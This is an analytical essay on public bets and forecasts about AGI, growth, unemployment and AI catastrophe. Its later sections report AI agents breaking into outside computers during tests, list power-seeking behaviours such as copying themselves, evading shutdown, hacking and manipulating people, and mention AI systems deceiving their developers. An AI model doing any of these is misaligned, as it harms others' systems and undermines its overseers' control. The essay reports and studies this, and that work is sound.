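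The people who admitted their mistakes had all written down forecasts precise enough to grade. Writing such a forecast may make people more honest about failure, or honest people may be more willing to write one. There are too few cases to tell which, and they don't show whether the losers changed their minds by the right amount. Only Christiano said beforehand how much a loss should change his view, so his later estimates for 2040 would be the best test of that.

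## Writing terms for AGI, mass unemployment and explosive growth

Barnett and Litt lost bets about test scores and mathematics papers. Many public claims about AI are broader, for example that it will soon do most office work, put millions out of a job or make the economy grow faster than ever. Several people have turned claims like these into bets that are still open. They had to pick an outcome an outsider could check, and each choice left out part of the original claim.

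| Expects the bigger change | Doubts it | What the first side needs | Deadline | Stakes | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output at four times its 2024 level, or at half of it | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
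| Manheim | Grilo | US unemployment above 8% | About mid-2027 | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% |
| Brundage | Marcus | AI that can do 8 of 10 tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% |
| The AI 2027 authors | Basch | A "superhuman coder" | End of 2028 | $100 against $100 | 50% |

### A bet on explosive growth

On 14 August 2026 Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, used the social network X to propose a bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive growth. By the next day he had agreed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms and the other bettors. MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them.

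MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so in a steadily growing economy the rule measures growth over the past year. That growth has usually been around 2%.

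Moll added the comparison with the peak to exclude recoveries from recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and then climbs to 102 within a year. It has grown by 16% that year but is only 2% above its old peak. After the Covid slump, US output in the spring of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier but barely above its level before the pandemic.

MacAskill proposed a clause under which only human beings count in the population. If statisticians ever counted AI systems as well, output and population could both double, leaving output per person unchanged. The clause protects his side from losing on this technicality if the rapid growth it is betting on does occur.

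The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates for each quarter over about three months. The bet ends as soon as any estimate shows a qualifying quarter, unless the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case the bettors wait for the third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. Waiting reduces the risk of an accidental result but doesn't remove it, since a first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet even if the bureau later cut it to 14.8%. If the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

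Nobody has put money in escrow. The terms describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation". Annan relied on the same kind of commitment when he bet with the two Russian physicists, who never paid him. Ho would owe Albanie and Cohen $100,000 each if they won. But locking up $300,000 for more than seven years would be expensive and might have put off some of the bettors.

The terms also leave two larger gaps. The first is that the rules don't require AI to cause the growth, although the document's title calls it "AI-driven". The US economy grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the country was mobilizing for war, so another mobilization on that scale could win the bet for MacAskill's side. The second is that MacAskill's side would lose even with growth of 14% a year for seven years, which would make Americans two and a half times as productive and which almost everybody would call explosive.

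An earlier bet avoids the second gap because it depends on the total change in world output. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. A fourfold rise in 20 years requires average growth of about 7% a year, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

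Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky instead of letting official figures decide it. He has promised to count production that statisticians might miss, for example if AI systems were building things in outer space that no person bought or used. Under Moll's terms, such activity would count only if it appeared in US GDP. Karnofsky wins if Caplan thinks it plausible that output crossed either threshold, which gives Karnofsky the benefit of some doubt but leaves him dependent on Caplan's honesty.

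### What a win would be worth

Moll and MacAskill's terms index the payments to consumer prices. This fixes a problem that put Murphy at a slight disadvantage in his inflation bet, where a win would have paid him in dollars that had lost value. Indexing doesn't account for an extra dollar mattering less to someone who is already rich.

If output per person jumped by 15% in a year, many people with savings would probably become much richer. Suppose that a dollar would then be worth half as much to Albanie as in an ordinary economy. He would win $4 for each dollar staked, but that $4 would be worth only $2 to him, so he would need a 33% chance of winning to break even, rather than the 20% the odds imply. Losing would likewise hurt Ho half as much, so he could sensibly take the bet even if he put the chance of explosive growth at 30%. If bettors reason this way, the odds understate how likely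 both sides think explosive growth is.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his personal wealth matters less. The timing of the payment matters more, because by the time official statistics show 15% growth, a charity may have few chances left to influence how AI develops.

Manheim, by contrast, called his bet on unemployment a useful hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right about the economy. If each dollar were worth 50% more to him in a slump, his break-even probability would drop from 33% to 25%.

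People who want to profit from explosive growth can also use financial markets. One person who declined a large bet with Grilo thought markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely, for instance through options that pay out if real interest rates become very high. Investors don't have to trust a stranger to pay them, but their investments leave no public record of their predictions.

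### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

The essayist Freddie deBoer is tired of predictions about AI. "Show, don't tell, prove, don't predict," he wrote in February 2026. But he then made one himself in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He offered to bet Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically "normal" on 14 February 2029.

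DeBoer chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective. He complained, in a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that terms like AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". He listed 17 conditions and would lose if even one failed.

| Area | What must be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%. At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force. No official occupational category has lost half its jobs. |
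| Output | GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years. |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level. Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year. |
| Companies | The median profit margin of the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%. The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500. |
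| Office work | Jobs in professional and business services are down by at most 35%. Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers are down by at most 45% in total. Median real pay in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60%. Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school. |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60. The top 1% get less than 35% of income. The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth. Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean. |

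Many readers found these ranges absurdly wide. GDP could grow by 10% a year, for example, and still satisfy deBoer's condition on output. In a comment on Kling's blog, deBoer (apparently) explained that he had found it difficult to set limits that a disaster unrelated to AI would not break, since Covid had pushed US unemployment to about 15% only a few years earlier.

Wide limits reduce false alarms, but they also exclude much of what people mean by disruption. DeBoer could still win the bet if AI pushed unemployment to 15% and eliminated a third of the jobs in professional services, though few people would call that economy normal.

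Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. This was a counter-offer, though the article presents it as acceptance with a longer deadline. The later deadline would give AI seven more years to break one of the conditions.

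In June 2026 Alexander published a fuller set of forecasts in *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimated a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of those jobs and doing half of them. He gave the gap a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. In the scenario he considers most typical, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

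So Alexander also thinks the economy will probably look fairly normal in early 2029, and the original bet would barely have tested their disagreement. If Alexander gave deBoer a 75% chance of winning and deBoer gave himself 95%, a win for deBoer would favour his view over Alexander's by less than 1.3 to 1. Similarly, Kling put deBoer's chance at about 60%, but he expects many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years, and he rejects deBoer's general scepticism about AI.

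A bet on AGI can easily confuse what AI can do with what employers use it for. After Alexander published his forecasts, a reader offered to bet against him on whether employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of 2027. The reader proposed odds of 3 to 1 to match Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by that year. But Alexander's 25% is for the ability, not the job losses. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and a diffusion gap of under three years also has a 25% chance, then the chance of both is about 6%. That is his implied chance, on this route, of AI doing half of knowledge work by about 2030, and fair odds would be 15 to 1.

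### How conditions combine

DeBoer's offer is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if every part of it is true. Conjunctions can be much less likely than they look. If 17 independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%.

Traders thought deBoer's chances were much better than that. In Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, they put his chance of meeting all 17 conditions at 60% on 18 February 2026 and 61% five days later. His conditions are not independent, because one event could break many of them at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an upheaval that breaks all 17, and that otherwise none fails. Each condition then still has a 90% chance of holding, and the chance that all 17 hold is also 90%.

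A companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, priced each condition separately. In April 2026 the prices ranged from 71% for occupational categories to 92% for the Gini coefficient, with productivity at 78%. Multiplying all 17 prices gives about 8%, which would be deBoer's chance of winning if the conditions were independent. His chance can't exceed the 71% for the least likely condition. The 60% price on deBoer winning is much closer to 71% than to 8%, which suggests that traders considered the conditions strongly linked, although the two sets of prices are two months apart.

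The separate prices may also be too low. Traders who buy a near-certainty at 92% must wait three years for a small gain in play money, so they have little reason to raise the price to 99%. One trader thought that each condition had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories. If so, there would be at least a 98% chance that the other 16 all hold, and the market would mainly be a bet on that one condition.

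The definition of "category" therefore matters a great deal. US statisticians sort jobs into 22 major groups and divide those into about 830 detailed occupations. Suppose each category has a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs within three years, whether from AI or another cause, independently of the others. The chance that at least one category loses half its jobs is then about 2% for the major groups and about 56% for the detailed occupations. Kling warned deBoer about a tiny category that might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders suggested interpreters and translators, much of whose work AI can already do.

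Even major occupational groups can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the economy. One trader noted that officials had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but the figures showed 88%. Part of the increase occurred because statisticians moved personal care aides into that group from another, which shrank as a result. A safer condition would specify the level of classification, set a minimum size and exclude the effect of changes in definition.

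Terms can also let somebody win if any one of several things happens, rather than requiring all of them. The AI Futures Project used the same reasoning in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a reply to critics, to explain why it expected AI to arrive somewhat later than in its *AI 2027* scenario. It supposed a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, any of which would slow AI down. None is likely on its own, so none belongs in the most likely story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%.

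A long list of bets is also less informative when their outcomes are linked. *AI 2027* invited challenges from sceptics and found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI would improve explosively in 2027 or 2028. Winning ten such bets would be barely more informative than winning one. *AI 2027* asked instead for conditional bets about what would happen if AI did improve explosively.

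### Unemployment and a market crash

Grilo and Manheim set a much lower unemployment threshold than deBoer. Manheim, who has worked as a superforecaster, wins $2,000 if the official US rate goes above 8% by about the middle of 2027, and otherwise pays Grilo $1,000. The rate exceeded 8% for long periods after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, so an ordinary recession could push it that high.

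The low limit makes the bet more likely to produce a surprise but harder to interpret. Manheim was pessimistic partly because of AI and partly because of President Trump's economic policy. If a trade war pushes unemployment to 9%, he will win without having shown anything about AI. Grilo could also win with unemployment at 5% after AI has sharply cut employment in a few professions, because people who lose office jobs may find other work. A critic of the bet expected roughly this outcome, with job losses concentrated in work that people can do remotely.

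They could have tested AI's effect more directly by comparing unemployment in occupations that AI affects strongly with unemployment in others. A recession usually hurts both groups, though not equally, while automation should widen the gap between them. But they would have had to argue longer about which jobs belong in each group, a problem they avoided by using the simple unemployment rate.

Grilo and Manheim named the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database as their source. Someone then asked what would happen if the figures stopped being reliable. Grilo thought the bet should still follow the published number. Manheim thought they should appoint an arbiter or cancel the bet if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons. Grilo was willing to do the same if they both agreed that the rate's reliability or definition had changed significantly.

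Another bet among people interested in AI risk, on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026, also raises the question of causes. In a discussion of how to define a crash, one person would count any collapse in AI companies' investment and valuations, even if other industries fell just as far. Someone else replied that equal falls would show the general economy dragging AI down, because annual AI spending was perhaps $200 billion to $600 billion in a world economy of about $100 trillion. No crash had come by early October 2026, and companies were still increasing their investment in AI, so whoever bet on a crash seemed likely to lose. That would not show that the investment was wise, because a bubble could still burst after the bet ends.

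### Eight tasks out of ten

Statistics measure AI's effects on society, but bettors can test for AGI more directly by listing tasks that an AI must be able to do. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten such tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They excluded tasks that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

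| Task | What could keep it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | There is no agreed test of knowing when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | The answers must be reliable, but the terms give no pass mark |
| Write obituaries as good as those in The New York Times | "Obvious" hallucinations count against it, and small errors may not |
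| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Somebody must choose which games to try |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | The more briefs the judges check, the likelier they are to find an invention |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Tests can find bugs but can't show that there are none |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Taste, and how much help people gave |
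| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Taste, and how much help people gave |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Whether they are "paradigm-shifting", and how much help people gave |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20 |

By late 2026, progress was easiest to see in mathematics. A judge might count OpenAI's ten results of that August towards the task about discoveries, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. But the terms require "little or no human involvement", and people helped write up the results.

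Marcus and Brundage have made the task of converting proofs easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on results already in computer libraries, or on results that one can trace back to those libraries with a little extra reading.

The coding task is a less clear case. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but professional engineers supervise it, and the task requires an AI to work from a plain description or with someone who can't program. Cotra judged that AI played games like Pokémon worse than a ten-year-old, but that judgement was already most of a year old. The reading and obituary tasks seem within reach of current models if the judges forgive rare mistakes.

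Three of the ten tasks involve Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standards. Brundage can fail only two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three even if AI manages all the others. If each of the three had a 30% chance, each of the other seven had a 95% chance, and all were independent, Brundage would win only about 52% of the time. A reader of the announcement thought the prize-level tasks went well beyond AGI and Marcus had got a good deal. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

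Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needed a 91% chance of winning to break even. These odds suggest that he was far more confident than Marcus, but the evidence is weaker because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won. The loser gives up only the right to choose which charity receives his money, a smaller loss than the money itself. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and warn readers not to infer anything from them about Marcus.

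A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the bet. An AI doesn't need to have done a task by the deadline, as long as one could have done it with modest resources, which the terms put at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This stops Brundage from losing merely because nobody had a commercial reason to try. However, the judges may have to decide whether an AI could have written a prize-worthy novel even if none has done so.

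### When forecasters expect "weakly general" AI

A task list can also go out of date. Since 2020 Metaculus has asked its users when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly announced. In July 2026 the median answer from about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028. That was later than the median a year earlier, even though AI had improved greatly on most tests during that year.

The question requires one system that can do four things:

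- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a test of common sense that involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten past exams in its training data.
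- Learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Turing test is probably the main obstacle, since the common-sense and mathematics questions are far easier than problems that AI now solves. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so somebody would have to organize an equivalent test and persuade Metaculus that it was strict enough. A chatbot would also have to hide its superhuman abilities, as in Kapor and Kurzweil's wager, and AI companies have little reason to train a model to do this.

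The limit on past exams causes a different problem. Companies train large language models on much of the internet, which contains many old SAT papers, and outsiders can't easily count how many a model has seen. In 2020 the limit was a sensible way to stop an AI from memorizing answers, but it now disqualifies some systems because their training data included too many past exams, whether or not they needed them to pass. The Atari game is perhaps the fairest of the four tests, though the same AI must also pass the other three.

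The median date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance each year that somebody arranges the tests and an AI passes them. The median wait is then about 2.4 years. If a year passes without this happening, the median wait is still 2.4 years, so the median date moves a year later.

A forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, is more critical of such changes. It says that Metaculus's date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year, and calls this kicking the can down the road. The post concedes that a moderate adjustment can be reasonable, and that nobody can say exactly when adjusting a forecast becomes repeating the same mistake. In July 2026, Metaculus's harder question, about a fully general system, had a median of October 2032. Alexander's median for AI that can do most knowledge work is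 2034. These forecasts are about different things, and most of that difference is lost when a headline calls each of them "the date for AGI".

### Who keeps the score

Official statistics are the hardest to dispute, but they reveal little about causes and may cross a threshold years after the AI responsible appears. Task lists are closer to what people mean by AGI, but they can become poor tests if the technology develops strengths nobody foresaw. A judge can allow for both problems by asking what the bettors meant, but the verdict is harder to predict and the losing side can more easily reject it, as Rootclaim did after the debate on the origin of Covid.

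*AI 2027* has made two bets that rely on judges. Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs a software company, will judge that bet. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that in April 2028 the scenario will look less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. The judges will be "some subset" of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AIs at that time.

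Kulveit's bet needs judges because no single number could compare two long stories about the future. The published description doesn't explain who picks the subset, how the judges should weigh a few large errors against many small ones, or which ranking identifies the top three AIs. The stakes are also unclear. The AI Futures Project post lists the payout as $800 if its own side wins and $100 if Kulveit wins. But it also describes offering odds of 8 to 1 as "basically giving money away to Jan", which makes sense only if the payouts are the other way round.

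AI judges are a particular problem in this case because *AI 2027* describes systems that deceive their developers. The more accurate the scenario proves, the less anyone should trust the AIs that assess it. Their training data may also include the scenario and years of arguments about it, and the companies that make them have an interest in how the public sees forecasts of danger. Human judges have interests too, but people can question them about their reasons and look at their past opinions. One precaution would be to choose the models and write their instructions now, then publish every answer. These models would be less capable than the ones available when the bet is judged, but nobody could tune them to the dispute afterwards.

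The evidence on AI as a forecaster is better. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. A July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

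The cup's questions took at most four months to settle, and its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The bets on AGI and growth run for years, and a forecaster at Mantic, a company that sells AI predictions, thinks people still forecast better than AI over such periods. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. Developers can test them on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. That works well for questions about oil prices, but there is no past arrival of AGI to test them on.

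AI forecasters could still help with bets by giving bettors a cheap outside estimate before they settle the terms. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The bettors could run several systems on their draft and see whether different wordings change the answer. On deBoer's offer, an automated account on Manifold argued that a fair price would be 85% to 90%, well above the market's 60%. It judged the ranges absurdly wide and thought productivity was probably the tightest. Other traders worried more about the wording on occupational categories, which the account had not mentioned.

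## Testing catastrophe claims before any catastrophe

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that AI will kill everyone, so people who want to test such claims have looked for events in the next few years that would change each side's mind. They have also made bets that pay the pessimist first, searched bond prices for signs that investors expect an upheaval, and scored forecasters on how well they predict one another.

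### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the adversarial collaboration that Tetlock helped to run. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

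Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

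Both groups' estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain at most part of the small fall.

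Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that killing everybody is hard. The concerned group said that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI safe goals, and that competition makes companies careless. But people can repeat an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still thought the other side had missed their point.

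### Measuring what an answer would be worth

The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from finding out the answer.

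Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%.

If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 15.7%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average her current 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%). Otherwise, she already expects to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now.

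One sceptic discovered this rule during the study. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change his forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. He realized his forecast was probably already too low, and was inclined to multiply it by ten.

The next step is to work out how much each answer would improve the forecaster's estimate. If *p* is her estimate now and *q* is her estimate after hearing the answer, the gain is:

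> *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much she would expect her logarithmic score to improve from using *q* instead of *p*, if *q* is right. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms to base 10.

| Answer in 2030 | Her chance of this answer | Her new estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI has copied itself and avoided shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 |
| No AI has done so | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 |

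Weighting the gains by their chances gives a value of information of about 0.0045. That is about 2% of the 0.217 or so she would expect to gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Still, the answer would either raise her estimate by 40% or lower it by about a fifth, and few other questions in the study did better for the concerned group.

The measure gives little weight to events that a person considers very unlikely, however alarming they would be. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. The question still scored poorly for the sceptics because they saw only about a 0.25% chance of this happening. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags".

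### What would change each side's mind

The table lists questions that scored well for each group, with that group's median answers. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row may not average out exactly.

| Question about the period up to 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk estimate if yes | Risk estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
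| Will top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Will an AI, acting on its own, have heavily influenced a democratic election? | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Will a developer try to disable one of its own AIs after it seeks power? | Sceptics | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers have halved their risk estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
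| Will two major powers have been in a declared war for at least a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Will there be a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AIs safe goals that experts agree should work? | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable if only important new evidence would change those people's minds, but the question doesn't specify that evidence. News that safety researchers had become less worried would have had no effect on the median sceptic, and the concerned group expected to become slightly more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds. Answering the question about researchers would therefore probably widen the disagreement.

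Some popular subjects of argument had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. A bet on the economy, like the one between Moll and MacAskill, may therefore do little to settle an argument about extinction.

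The METR question was expected to narrow the disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought a negative result more likely, so they could expect the gap to narrow by about one point, or 5%.

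The two sides would thus converge mainly because several uneventful years had reassured the concerned participants. A few of them said the alarming result would make them less worried, because it would mean that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities by 2030.

Each group had only 11 people, so some of these rankings are partly luck. To see how much, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and checked how often the rankings changed.

 

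The sceptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of their other questions in about 75% of these samples. Many of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions changed places so easily that their order means little.

### Power-seeking and the incidents of 2026

Sceptics often said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that a real demonstration might. The question about a developer disabling its own AI was an attempt to define one. The answer is yes if, by 2030, developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million to develop, by choice or because a regulator forces them to, after the AI does at least one of these things on its own:

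- obtains a large amount of computing power
- opens or takes over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- tries to manipulate people into acting for it
- gets into the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquires or interferes with weapons
- takes steps to spread itself or to get round limits on its activities
- engages in hacking or cyberattacks

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Hacking is on the list whatever the AI's goal, so an agent that breaks into a system to cheat on a test would qualify. Leading models also very probably cost more than $10 million. Whether the developers tried to "disable or destroy" the AI is less certain. Stopping the agents might count as disabling them, but someone could reasonably argue that a temporary pause does not.

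A yes would favour the concerned group's forecast of this event by 6 to 1, because that group's median was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. It would have much less effect on the argument about extinction. By the participants' own figures from 2023, the median sceptic's probability of extinction would rise only to 0.20% and the median concerned participant's to 30%, leaving them further apart in percentage points than before.

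The sceptics' small adjustment may reflect the kind of event they imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a person who doubts AI is dangerous will tend to picture a harmless event that meets the criteria on a technicality, while a worried person pictures something frightening. A sceptic who pictured a harmless event could therefore react more strongly to a real attack than the 2023 forecast implies. The study gave participants aliases, so outsiders can't tell whether any have revised their estimates since the incidents unless they come forward.

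The incidents don't settle the METR question, because an evaluator would have to conclude that AIs could do all three things on the list, in the real world or in a close simulation. Hacking may be part of acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, but that isn't enough. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one of the criteria would be especially hard for a model designed for specialized computers, and would take a team of human engineers.

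Most of the study's questions will have answers by 2030, but much of the disagreement is about later dates. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and a sceptic who expects the danger that late has no reason to expect signs of it by 2030.

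The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should trust the risk estimates of whichever group proves more accurate about 2030. In its earlier tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, which gives little reason for such trust.

### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist who bets that the world will end could not collect after winning, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

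Caplan (2017) bet Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan has already paid $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. If everything looks normal then, the bettors must treat the world as not having ended, even if someone suggests an AI is deceiving them. Yudkowsky's heir inherits the debt if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

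Doubling money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year, so Caplan saw the wager mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner noted that nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either, and thought the wager differed from other loans in the publicity it brought.

The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and the other on the US presidential election. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed using that streak to help humanity survive. He wrote that the idea did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

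A reader of Caplan's post described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a different bet. The reader will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world survives. This bet comes closer to testing the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the passing of a date can't settle it, but it could stay open forever if nobody builds a superintelligence.

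In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second wager, with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Repayment would equal roughly 21% annual interest on top of inflation over about 3.7 years.

Whether this is a good deal for Colbourn depends on how else he could raise the money. The table compares the bet with ordinary loans, using inflation-adjusted interest rates.

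| Source of $250 | Debt in 2030 if the world survives | Debt if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with Caplan | $500 | Nothing |
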